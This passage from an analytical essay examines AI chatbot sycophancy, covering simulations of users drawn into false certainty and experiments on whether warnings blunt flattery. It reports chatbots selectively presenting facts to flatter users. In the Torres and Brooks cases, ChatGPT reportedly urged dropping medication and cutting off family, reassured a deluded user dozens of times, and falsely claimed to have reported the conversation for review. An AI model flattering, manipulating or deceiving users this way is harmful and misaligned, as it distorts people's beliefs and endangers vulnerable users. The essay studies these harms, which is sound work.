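At π = 1, warned users are close to the second row and unwarned users to the third. Both groups' listeners have the same average belief, but the warned users' listeners are about 40 percent less likely to end up confidently wrong. In Konigsberg's own proof, warned users also cause strictly less contagion than unwarned users, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that warned users are more dangerous.

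The 5.5 percent in the second row is still a real harm within the model, and it supports part of his case. An undecided user can convince a listener of a falsehood by chance, because the listener mistakes her guesses for observations. But this depends on the rule that she must always report a fact. A real person who had learned to distrust her chatbot might say she didn't know, which would give a listener no reason to become confident of anything.

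Third parties still lose out, though in a weaker sense. If a chatbot flatters the user instead of informing her, her friends miss out on what she could have told them, and warning her cannot make up for that. Whether this counts as harm depends on the comparison. Her friends are worse off than if she had used an impartial chatbot, but on average no worse off than if she had used none. Teaching listeners to discount what warned users say would help if those users were spreading a hidden bias. But if the users simply know too little, more discounting would not improve their listeners' average belief, and both groups would need a better source of facts. Training chatbots not to flatter, which Konigsberg recommends, makes sense in either case.

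## Warned users and a chatbot that states only true facts

The sycophantic chatbot of the last three sections could make things up, and an obvious safeguard is to prevent that. Chandra and colleagues therefore also tested a factual sycophant, which never invents anything but still flatters. When it flatters, it reports whichever of the two facts it has drawn better supports the opinion the user has just voiced. In the earlier example of the autism study and the allergic reaction, a user who has said that vaccines worry her will hear about the reaction. If both facts count against her opinion, the chatbot still has to report one of them, and so contradicts her.

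Chandra and colleagues compare the chatbot that states only true facts to one that uses retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and then writes its answer from them. Such a chatbot can cite its sources, but its developers may still have trained it to win users' approval. The marketing news site PPC Land points out that the industry has treated retrieval with citations as the solution to unreliable answers, so this part of the simulation tests a remedy companies already rely on.

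### What selection does to an unwarned user

True facts can mislead a user who doesn't know how the chatbot chose them. Unwarned users became certain of the false answer less often with the factual sycophant than with the chatbots that invent facts. But their rate of catastrophic spirals still rose with the sycophancy rate π, and was already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1.

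The model's definitions show how much protection the ban on invention gives. (The paper presents neither this calculation nor the others in this section.) When the user voices the false view, a flattering reply supports it unless both facts favour the truth, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. So flattery succeeds 64 percent of the time, where a chatbot free to invent would always succeed. Once she is nearly certain of the false view, the next reply confirms it with probability

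0.64π + 0.4 × (1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.24π

This exceeds one half only when π, the share of flattering replies, is above 5/12, or about 42 percent. With the hallucinating sycophant, a false belief could sustain itself once about one reply in six was flattering.

| Sycophancy rate π | Belief in the falsehood beyond which an unwarned user drifts deeper | Unwarned users who become falsely certain, factual sycophant | The same, hallucinating sycophant |
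|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none | at most 1.3% | about 3% |
| 0.5 | 92% | at most 6% | about 30% |
| 1 | 71% | at most 15% | 50% |

An undecided user is also safer at the start. She voices each view half the time, so the chatbot's selections for one side cancel those for the other, and the next reply favours the truth with probability 0.6 at every value of π. Selection starts to work against her only after a run of replies that happen to favour the false view.

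### Two safeguards together

A sycophantic chatbot that states only true facts misleads unwarned users less than one that hallucinates, and warned users spiral far less than unwarned ones. A warned user talking to a factual chatbot has both protections, and so should be the safest.

A warned user talking to the factual sycophant is much safer than an unwarned user. But Chandra and colleagues found that her rate of catastrophic spirals rises with the sycophancy rate, π, and is significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. With the hallucinating sycophant, the rate falls again when π is high, but with the factual one it does not. They conclude that the factual sycophant is more effective at causing spirals in warned users. The rates are still low, and the graph's axis again ends at 1.5 percent. At π = 0.1, only the hallucinating sycophant's rate is significantly above the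 baseline, so the factual one may not be worse at every setting.

A chatbot that can state only true facts therefore seems more dangerous to a warned user than one that can also lie. Chandra and colleagues "surmise" that this happens because selecting among true facts leaves less statistical evidence than making facts up.

### Is selection harder to detect?

The factual sycophant agrees with the true view with probability 0.6 + 0.24π and with the false view with probability 0.4 + 0.24π. If a user voices both views equally often, it agrees with her in an average of 0.5 + 0.24π of its replies, compared with 0.5 + 0.5π for the hallucinating sycophant.

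| Sycophancy rate π | Agreements in 100 replies, factual sycophant | Agreements in 100 replies, hallucinating sycophant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 55 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 62 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 69 | 90 |
| 1 | 74 | 100 |

These counts typically vary by about five by chance alone, and at π = 0.2 the factual sycophant's extra agreement is no larger than that. The extra agreement is about half the size at every value of π, so the user needs roughly four times as many replies to notice it with the same confidence.

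The factual sycophant is hard to detect, but a user who fails to detect it is less likely to be led far astray than one talking to the hallucinating sycophant. When a user keeps repeating one opinion to the hallucinating sycophant, any long-run agreement rate above 60 percent could mean either that she is right or that the chatbot is flattering her. With the factual sycophant, the rate is between 60 and 84 percent if she is right and between 40 and 64 percent if she is wrong, so only rates from 60 to 64 percent are ambiguous. She can therefore usually learn whether vaccines are safe, even though she may never learn how much the chatbot flatters her.

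### A chatbot that remains worth listening to

The extra spirals may have another explanation. The factual sycophant agrees with the true view 20 percentage points more often than with the false one, whatever the value of π. For the hallucinating sycophant, this gap is 0.2 × (1 − π), which shrinks to zero as flattery increases. A warned user rightly learns to ignore the hallucinating sycophant, so she rarely becomes certain of anything. She rightly keeps listening to the factual sycophant, so her beliefs move further, whether toward the true view or the false one.

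The difference shows in how much weight a perfect reasoner gives each reply. The figures are for a reasoner who knows π and knows that the chatbot never makes up facts.

| Sycophancy rate π | Agreement, hallucinating | Contradiction, hallucinating | Agreement, factual | Contradiction, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.5 | 1.38 | 1.71 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1.96 |
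| 1 | 1 | never happens | 1.31 | 2.25 |

The factual sycophant's agreement keeps most of its value as evidence even at π = 1, and its contradictions gain value. A chatbot that always flatters contradicts the user only when both facts are against her, so one contradiction gives her evidence about two facts, with a combined strength of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. By the measure used in the last section, a perfect reasoner who understands the flattery gets an average of 0.099 to 0.118 of evidence per reply at π = 1, slightly more than the 0.081 she would get from an impartial chatbot.

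Suppose the user knows that π, the rate at which the chatbot flatters, is 0.5, so she has nothing left to detect. In 100 rounds with the factual sycophant, she has roughly a 90 percent chance of becoming certain of the truth and a 0.8 percent chance of becoming certain, at some point, of the falsehood. With the hallucinating sycophant, the chances are roughly 25 percent and 0.2 percent. The factual sycophant still produces more false certainty, so difficulty of detection can't be the whole reason for the difference between the two chatbots.

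Having to infer π probably explains much of the rise in false certainty as π increases. If users knew π, their rate of false certainty with the factual sycophant would climb only from about 0.7 percent at π = 0 to about 0.8 percent at π = 1, a difference that would be hard to detect with 10,000 conversations at each setting. The rise is clearer in the simulations, where the user has to infer π. If she assumes that π is 0.5 when it is really 1, and keeps voicing the false view, her odds on that view grow by about 10 percent per round on average instead of staying level. With the hallucinating sycophant, the same mistake raises her odds by about 14 percent per round, but she soon corrects it because the chatbot always agrees with her.

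Two more outputs from the simulation would show how much each explanation contributes. The first is the rate of spirals among users who know π. Any difference between the chatbots that remains among these users can't be due to detection. The second is the number of users who become certain of the truth. If the factual sycophant's users spiral more because they keep listening, this number should rise proportionally, with about one user becoming certain of the falsehood for every hundred who become certain of the truth. A much higher share of falsely certain users would suggest undetected flattery. Chandra and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could run both checks.

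If the worked figures are right, a warned user is safer with the hallucinating sycophant than with the factual one mainly because she learns less from what it says, and she would be safer still with a chatbot that told her nothing. The result is therefore not a good reason to tolerate chatbots that make things up.

### Two facts are very few

These results all depend on the chatbot having only two facts to pick from in each round, a setting that Chandra and colleagues chose for convenience. A real chatbot that searches the web has thousands, and the more facts it has, the more likely at least one of them suits the user.

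| Facts to choose from | Flattery succeeds for the true view | Flattery succeeds for the false view | π above which a false belief sustains itself in an unwarned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 64% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 94% | 78% | 0.26 |
| 5 | 99% | 92% | 0.19 |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.17 |
| Free to invent | 100% | 100% | 0.17 |

With ten facts, requiring the chatbot to state only true ones barely protects an unwarned user. The constant 20-point gap also disappears, because it arises only with exactly two facts. At π = 1 with ten facts, the chatbot agrees with the true view only about half a point more often than with the false one. A warned user would then learn as little from it as from the hallucinating sycophant, and the surprising difference between the two chatbots should vanish. The simulation probably overstates both how much a factual chatbot helps unwarned users and how much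 it increases the risk to warned ones.

Economists who study disclosure have reached a similar result for a source with a fixed aim. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sender who wants the receiver to believe one thing and may show only some of the true evidence. Having more evidence to choose from has two opposite effects. The sender can more easily find something that makes a bad case look good, but when even the best available item is poor, the receiver learns a great deal from it, much as a user does from the factual sycophant's contradictions. With enough evidence, the first effect outweighs the second. In the paper's set-up, the beliefs of a perfectly rational receiver who sees one item should have a correlation with the truth of 0.48 if the sender had only that item, 0.45 if the sender picked it from ten, and 0.05 if the sender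 picked it from fifty.

### How people treat what a source leaves out

The warned user in the model makes full allowance for the facts she doesn't hear. People often make much less.

Farina and colleagues tested their theory on 414 students. A sender saw the colour of an urn, red or yellow, and some lettered balls drawn from it, and could show a receiver one or three of them. The letter A was more common in the red urn, and the sender earned more the more strongly the receiver believed that the urn was red. Receivers knew how many balls the sender had to choose from and grew more sceptical as that number rose, but they remained too optimistic in every version of the game. Their errors were about as large when the sender had picked the best balls as when the sender had visibly shown fewer than the rules allowed. Senders often showed fewer only when they had no more balls than they were allowed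 to show. With ten or fifty balls available, they nearly always showed as many as they could, so the message looked complete.

People aren't suspicious enough even when they can see that information is missing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simpler game in which senders tended to reveal good news and withhold bad news. Many receivers were too trusting about what senders withheld unless they got repeated feedback. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports an experiment in which senders could disclose two attributes instead of one, which is closer to the chatbot with two facts. Senders expected receivers to be especially wary if only one attribute was disclosed, but receivers did not become more sceptical.

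The source in these games pushes in one direction. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested a source that follows the user's opinion, as the factual sycophant does. A computer drew six numbers between 50 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that fitted the guess, adding others only if fewer than three did. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

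In one task the first number was 150, and a participant who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. Those four numbers average 130, but the two missing numbers had to be below 100, so someone who allowed for them would answer 110. The median answer was 120. In a control group, whose screen also showed a typical low value in place of each missing number, the median answer was 110. Enke scored answers from 0 for full allowance to 1 for completely ignoring the missing numbers. The average was about 0.5, but of 224 participants in three versions of the task, 74 usually reasoned almost perfectly and 51 usually ignored the missing numbers. Practice with feedback did not improve participants' answers.

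Enke's participants knew more about their source than any warning could tell a chatbot user, since they knew its exact rule and how many numbers it had left out. A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the computer had not shown still helped, cutting the average score from 0.5 to 0.3. The participants already knew that the source was biased, but many had not thought about the missing evidence while working out an answer.

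In Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle, the confirming agent was in effect a factual sycophant with an unlimited supply of facts. If someone guessed "numbers that go up by two", it might show them 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule.

A person who takes each true fact at face value matches the model's unwarned user, even if she has read warnings. Barring the chatbot from inventing facts lowers her risk, but by less as the chatbot has more facts to choose from. The finding that a factual sycophant is more dangerous than one that can invent facts applies to a user who correctly accounts for everything the chatbot leaves out. In a much easier task, about a third of Enke's participants usually came close to doing that.

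## From ideal reasoners to real people

Chandra and colleagues extend their results from simulated users to real ones by arguing that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. If an ideal reasoner can be misled, they write, "we should not be surprised if humans are as well". The argument assumes that nobody resists false certainty better than an ideal reasoner, and that real users are in roughly the situation the model describes.

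### What the ideal reasoner is best at

Bayes' rule makes beliefs as accurate as the evidence allows, on average, but it doesn't minimise the risk of false certainty. A person who never lets herself be more than 95 percent sure of anything can't enter a catastrophic spiral. A cynic who listens to the chatbot only when it contradicts her would almost never enter one either, because contradictions always push against the view she has just voiced and so keep her belief near the middle. Both people would learn less than the model's warned user, but they would also spiral less. The ideal reasoner therefore sets an upper limit on how much people can learn from the chatbot, but real people could become certain of a falsehood less often than it does.

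The simulation shows that good reasoning does not rule out a spiral. Chandra and colleagues go further and advise developers and policymakers not to see delusional spirals as a symptom of "lazy, irrational, or fallacious thinking". But the model shows only that spirals can happen without such thinking, not that real ones do. For warned users, it even suggests that such thinking contributes to real spirals, because warned ideal reasoners spiral far less often than unwarned ones. If real people who know about flattery spiral nearly as often as people who don't, the small risk that remains for a warned ideal reasoner can't be the main reason. Either they fail to use what they know, or the model leaves out something important.

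### Where the user starts

The simulated user begins at 50 percent, but hardly anyone is undecided about whether the world is a simulation. A user who starts closer to the truth is less likely to spiral. The size of this effect can be calculated from the model's definitions, although the paper does not do so. The table shows the chance that a user ever becomes 99 percent sure of the falsehood.

| Belief in the falsehood at the start | Unwarned, impartial chatbot | Unwarned, π = 0.5 | Ceiling for a warned user, averaged over all values of π |
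|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | about 30% | 1% |
| 90% | 9% | about 95% | 9% |

An unwarned user who starts out 90 percent sure of the truth is about a hundred times safer than one who starts undecided. That is more protection than the ceiling guarantees a warned user who starts undecided. The flattery itself helps protect her, because she mostly voices the true view and the chatbot mostly agrees. Her risk stays below half a percent at every sycophancy rate.

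The bottom row describes someone who already believes the falsehood when she opens the chat. Without a warning, she is almost sure to become certain of it. With a warning, her average risk is still one in eleven, roughly what it would be with an impartial chatbot.

People probably come to believe outlandish things, despite the protection of strong prior knowledge, because real conversations don't stay on one yes-or-no question. Allan Brooks, a Canadian who came to believe he had found a world-changing mathematical formula, began by discussing thought experiments. A conversation can pass through many smaller claims, each fairly plausible to someone who has accepted the one before, so the user may never weigh the final claim against what she believed at the start.

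Real chatbots can also suggest bolder opinions than the user's own, which the model's chatbot never does. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the ideas under discussion. The chatbots often rephrased a user's remark, extended it, and told the user that it had large implications.

### What else the model leaves out

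A real user can consult someone else, which can undo much of the effect of a chatbot's flattery. Suppose a user is 99 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, and she asks a doctor who answers such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. If the doctor says vaccines are safe, that answer has a likelihood ratio of 19 (0.95 / 0.05) and lowers her belief to 84 percent. If a second doctor agrees, and the two doctors' errors are independent, her belief falls to about 22 percent. She could also stop talking to the chatbot or search for the facts herself.

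A real user doesn't have to state an opinion, whereas the simulated user always does, which gives the chatbot something to agree with. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic the reply is.

Other things the model leaves out make real people less safe than its simulated user. She sometimes states the answer she thinks less likely, but many people would state the view they lean towards. If an unwarned user did that in every round, her chance of becoming certain of the falsehood at π = 0.5 would rise from about 30 to about 38 percent.

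When the model's chatbot flatters, it changes sides as soon as the user does. Real chatbots seem to be more persistent. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) fitted statistical models to about 390,000 messages from 19 users with delusions, to see how well earlier delusional messages predicted later ones. After a user's delusional message, the chance that the chatbot would endorse a delusion rose sharply but briefly. The chatbot's influence on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. Over whole conversations, the largest total influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

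A model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot merely echoed the user. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots changed anyone's mind. Something outside the chat, such as a bad night's sleep, could have affected what a user wrote for hours afterwards. Mehta and colleagues point out that the decisive experiment would be unethical because it would expose people to delusional chatbots on purpose.

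Attachment and the amount of conversation matter too. All the users Moore and colleagues studied expressed friendship towards the chatbot and treated it as sentient. Conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. The logs contain about 20,000 messages per user, compared with 100 rounds in the simulation. A person may also want the chatbot to be right, unlike the simulated user.

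The simulated rates are probably far too high for most people on most subjects, because the model omits their outside sources and strong prior beliefs. But the rates for warned users may be far too low for someone who spends weeks alone with a chatbot and wants its story to be true.

### Two men who suspected flattery

Chandra and colleagues use two cases to motivate modelling a warned user. One is that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that the world around him was false and that he had to unplug his mind to escape it. *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025) recounts that ChatGPT reportedly told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his family and friends, and he did. He therefore lost contact with the people who might have corrected him.

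Brooks's episode lasted about three weeks and included about 300 hours of conversation and more than a million words. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues write in *The Rise of "AI Psychosis"* that it reassured him more than fifty times. When he asked, "You're not just hyping me up, right?", it replied that it was not. The model's sycophant would have agreed with his doubt. ChatGPT also offered an explanation for why the world had not noticed him, and told him, "You don't need confirmation, you need reconnection."

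According to Chandra and colleagues, chat transcripts show that both men came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral. Outside evidence weakened Brooks's beliefs more than suspicion did. Michigan Public (2026) reports that he began to doubt when nobody he had contacted replied. He lost his certainty after he took ChatGPT's claims to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which eventually told him that they weren't possible.

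People who know that a chatbot is unreliable can still find some of its claims hard to reject. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes Steven Adler's analysis of the full transcript of Brooks's conversation. Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, found that after Brooks realised ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions, it repeatedly told him that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI for human review, though it had no means of doing so. Adler knew how these systems worked, but found the claim so convincing that he asked OpenAI whether it was true.

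Torres and Brooks also began to suspect flattery only when they were already deep in a false belief, whereas the model's warned user knows about it from the first round. For an ideal reasoner, a late warning would be as good as an early one, because she would reassess every reply. Suppose she has said "dangerous" twelve times, the chatbot has agreed each time, and she is 99.2 percent sure. If she then learned what the warned user knows, her belief would fall at once to 60 percent. A real person remembers the conclusion much better than the replies that led to it, and may already have reorganised their life around it.

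Two cases can't show how often suspicion fails. Journalists wrote about Torres and Brooks because things went badly wrong, and someone who suspected flattery and closed the chat would never make the news. The cases also can't show what a warning on the first day would have done, or whether the two men would have spiralled for longer without their suspicions. Neither had a known history of mental illness, but Jutla and colleagues caution that people in such cases may have had an unrecognised or unreported vulnerability.

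### People who notice and don't mind

Interviews and surveys suggest that awareness may also fail to protect people because some don't mind being flattered. Chandra and colleagues cite four studies of how people react when they detect sycophancy. Some participants grew sceptical, as the model's warned user does. One compared the chatbot to a yes-man and said that "you tend not to take them seriously". Others accepted or even welcomed the flattery, including one who described the chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

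The second reaction has no counterpart in the model, whose user wants only to know the answer. A person who enjoys the agreement may understand a warning and still see no reason to act on it. These studies examined different questions and were often small (*Flattering to deceive*, which tested whether sycophancy erodes trust, had 100 participants), so they show that both reactions exist but not how common each one is.

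Many people don't notice when a chatbot is sycophantic. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which participants tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone with that impression could accept that chatbots flatter their users and still believe that her own doesn't. The experiments also separated two parts of sycophancy. One-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in participants' certainty and in the extremity of their attitudes, while validation accounted for their enjoyment. People who watch out for compliments may therefore be guarding against the less harmful part.

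### Does flattery distort real decisions?

The largest experiment on the question found that an ordinary, measurably sycophantic chatbot made people's choices less extreme. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) recruited about 1,500 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30, including how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how much tax someone owed.

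For each decision, a participant first said which way she was leaning. The experimenters then randomly assigned her to decide without help, to talk to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or to talk to one with an extra instruction to make her feel confident in her leaning. She then made her choice. If flattery entrenches people, those who leaned in opposite directions should end up further apart after talking to a chatbot.

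The ordinary chatbot did flatter participants. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and on each of the 30 decisions, it agreed with participants more than it disagreed. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models, and every one raised more supporting points than opposing ones.

The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chatbot, their choices differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The ordinary chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The estimated gap shrank for 25 of the 30 decisions, and only the decision about how much to pay for two bags of coffee showed even marginally significant evidence of widening. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent had expected the gap to widen.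 On questions with a correct answer, people's errors were also 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

One transcript suggests how this happened. A participant was leaning towards signing up for more dull counting jobs. The chatbot agreed that more jobs would bring in more money, but warned that repetitive work can feel longer than people expect. A reply can support what someone is leaning towards and still mention the main argument against it, which they may not have thought of.

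More flattery did push people towards their initial leanings, as the model predicts. With the extra instruction, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent and the moderating effect almost disappeared. The gap was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without a chatbot, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the ordinary chatbot, useful information outweighed the effect of flattery.

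Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that participants may also have discounted the flattery, much as employers discount good grades from a school where everyone gets them. They did not test this directly, but they did ask participants what worried them about AI. Those who named sycophancy or flattery responded to the chatbot in much the same way as everyone else. Of all the participants, they most resemble the model's warned user. The comparison is loose, because nobody assigned the worry at random and a person can name a problem in a survey without thinking of it during a chat.

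### How both experiments can be right

This result is compatible with Batista and Griffiths's finding that participants solved the number puzzle far less often with an ordinary chatbot than with random examples. A flattering chatbot can easily be worse than an impartial source and still better than no help. Batista and Griffiths compared the chatbot with an impartial source and had no group that worked without AI, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared it with no help at all.

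The simulation gives the same two results. An undecided user who never consults a chatbot can only guess. At π = 0.5, most unwarned users end up leaning towards the truth, so the chatbot helps on average. But far more unwarned users become certain of the falsehood than they would with an impartial chatbot.

The tasks also differed in what the chatbot could contribute. In the number puzzle it could do little except supply examples, and examples that fitted a participant's guess taught her almost nothing. (The comparison between the ordinary chatbot and random examples was also exploratory, as Batista and Griffiths had not listed it among their hypotheses in advance, but the difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance.) In a decision about savings or taxes, the chatbot could explain the problem or raise a point the participant had missed. The harm from flattery should therefore depend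 on how much else a reply contains. Someone who asks about a pension will usually get useful facts along with the flattery, while someone who asks about a private theory of the universe may get little but agreement, because there are few relevant facts to report.

Neither experiment came close to a delusional spiral. The conversations lasted minutes, and few participants probably cared deeply about the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann say that flattery may do more harm where people's identity or self-image is at stake. They cite work by Rathje and colleagues on four divisive political issues, in which standard chatbots did not change attitudes but deliberately sycophantic ones sometimes did.

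Rare outcomes are also hard to detect in an average. By OpenAI's estimate, a sample of 1,500 weekly users would include about one person with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a chatbot slightly improved nearly everyone's judgement but badly misled that one person, the average would still improve.

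## Experiments that showed people a warning

Conlon and Schwardmann could only compare people who already worried about flattery with people who didn't. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) decided at random who got a warning.

### A banner above a flattering chatbot

The researchers recruited people who had been through a dispute like one of four short scenarios, such as leaving someone out or getting involved in someone else's business. In the final sample, 2,610 participants each discussed their own dispute with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the participant asked about it.

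Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and only the banner above the chat varied. One group had no banner, and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." The other two groups saw a notice that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". One of these groups also read that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot, how far they had been in the right, and how willing they were to apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. The table shows each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations. The last two rows include 95 percent confidence intervals.

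| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | no clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | no clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | no clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change |
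| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

Even the clearest of these effects is small. With an effect of 0.18, a randomly chosen participant who was warned would trust the chatbot less than a randomly chosen participant who was not about 55 percent of the time.

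Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two flattery warnings made participants slightly less trusting of the chatbot and less inclined to return to it. But participants felt just as understood as without a warning, and the warnings did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

### What the result leaves open

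Before collecting data, Ibrahim and colleagues chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would interest them. They would conclude that a banner had failed only if its confidence interval ruled out a benefit that large. The two flattery warnings produced four results on rightness and repair, and only one meets this standard. For the warning that mentioned harms, the interval for willingness to repair ends at 0.09. The other three intervals allow benefits of up to 0.17, 0.19 and 0.20. By the study's own rule these three results are inconclusive, so the data don't fully support the title's "but not its influence".

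The difference between the effect on what people thought of the chatbot and the effect on how it influenced them is also smaller than the significance results suggest. Perceived objectivity fell by 0.11, which is statistically significant, and the feeling of being in the right fell by nearly as much, 0.08 or 0.09, which is not. An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group, roughly three times as many as this one had, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.09.

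A more basic problem is that Ibrahim and colleagues gave every participant a sycophantic chatbot, so nobody can calculate what share of the harm their warnings removed. A reduction of 0.09 standard deviations would be less than a fifth of the harm if sycophancy had raised participants' feeling of being in the right by 0.5, but more than half if it had raised it by only 0.15. Earlier experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used the same kind of dispute and did include non-sycophantic chatbots. They found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer that they were right and less willing to make up. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) also used a suitable comparison, a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

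Even if a participant heeded the warning and ignored all the flattery, she would only return to the opinion she had before the chat, which may well have been that she was right. The chatbot gave her little reason to reconsider, since its instructions were to take her side and not to bring up an apology. Ignoring the flattery also wouldn't tell her how the other person saw the dispute.

### Why the model does not explain the failure

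The chatbot in this experiment always took the participant's side, which corresponds to a sycophancy rate close to 1. In the model, a warned user is safest at that rate, because constant agreement is a strong sign of flattery.

Suppose a simulated user starts out 50 percent sure of an opinion and voices it in eight rounds, and the chatbot agrees each time. She ends up 96 percent sure if she is unwarned and just under 60 percent sure if she is warned. These figures follow from the definitions in Chandra and colleagues' paper, which does not report them. A quarrel with a friend isn't a series of facts with known reliability, so there is no reason to expect these exact figures from people. But the warned and unwarned groups differed by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, far less than they should have if warnings worked on people as they do in the model.

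Ibrahim and colleagues' participants also did not have to distinguish occasional flattery from honest confirmation, because the chatbot agreed with them every time. If the warnings really had little effect on them, the reason must be something the MIT model leaves out.

### Knowing about flattery and resisting it

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning may change people's considered opinion of the chatbot while the flattery works through their feelings. Their data fit this idea, since the warnings didn't reduce participants' sense that the chatbot understood and cared for them.

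Research on human flattery found a similar effect. *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (Chan and Sengupta, 2010) studied people who read a shop's leaflet praising their taste. Readers could see the motive and judged the shop less favourably for it when they thought about it, but they also had a more favourable gut reaction that continued to affect their behaviour. The parallel is incomplete because that lasting reaction was a liking for the shop, whereas the chatbot's users liked the chatbot a little less and kept their good opinion of themselves.

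The experiments that PsyPost describes also provide evidence against an explanation based on feelings, because one-sided facts did more than validation to make people certain. But those experiments weren't about personal conflicts. In a private quarrel, the chatbot has few facts to select from beyond what the user has told it, so warmth may contribute more to the user's certainty.

Another possibility is that people accept the warning but think it applies to others, which psychologists call the third-person effect. Participants evidently applied the warning to their own chatbot to some extent, because they rated it as less objective, but they may still have believed that its flattery had no effect on them. People can misjudge such effects badly, and someone who can't feel an influence doesn't know how much to correct for it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations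 with AI, people's ratings of how persuasive the AI had been did not reflect the measured differences in how far their opinions moved.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that a warning may give people a false sense of understanding the system, which makes them rely on it more. This explanation has the weakest support of the three. *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, a report in Neuroscience News, offers some indirect support. It reports that people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. But that knowledge was not randomly assigned, and overrating one's own performance is different from trusting a chatbot too much. In the banner experiment itself, both flattery warnings slightly lowered participants' feeling of being in the right, so there was no sign that they backfired.

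People may also correct too little for a bias. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from an adviser who had a better view of it. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high. When the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest, people discounted the advice, but not enough. The advisers, who knew about the disclosure, also exaggerated more. The people who knew about the conflict therefore made worse estimates than those who didn't.

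Only half of that explanation applies to the banners. The chatbot had the same instructions in every group, so it couldn't respond to the disclosure by flattering users more. But insufficient correction by users would produce the small change in the right direction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. It also matches Enke's experiment, where participants on average adjusted about half as much as they should have.

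### Warnings about persuasion

Some warnings have clearly reduced a chatbot's influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with chatbots set up to change their minds. Some participants first read in a short notice that developers or others can prompt a language model to persuade or manipulate, and that it may emphasise one side of an issue. Across two experiments, the warnings reduced the change in participants' opinions by an average of 48 percent.

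That percentage is less certain than its confidence interval of 37 to 60 percent suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effect in points instead, the warnings reduced the shift by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Opinions in the control groups had moved by an average of 8.4 points, so this was a reduction of a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently. By either one, the warnings helped, and the benefit is too consistent to be plausibly due to chance.

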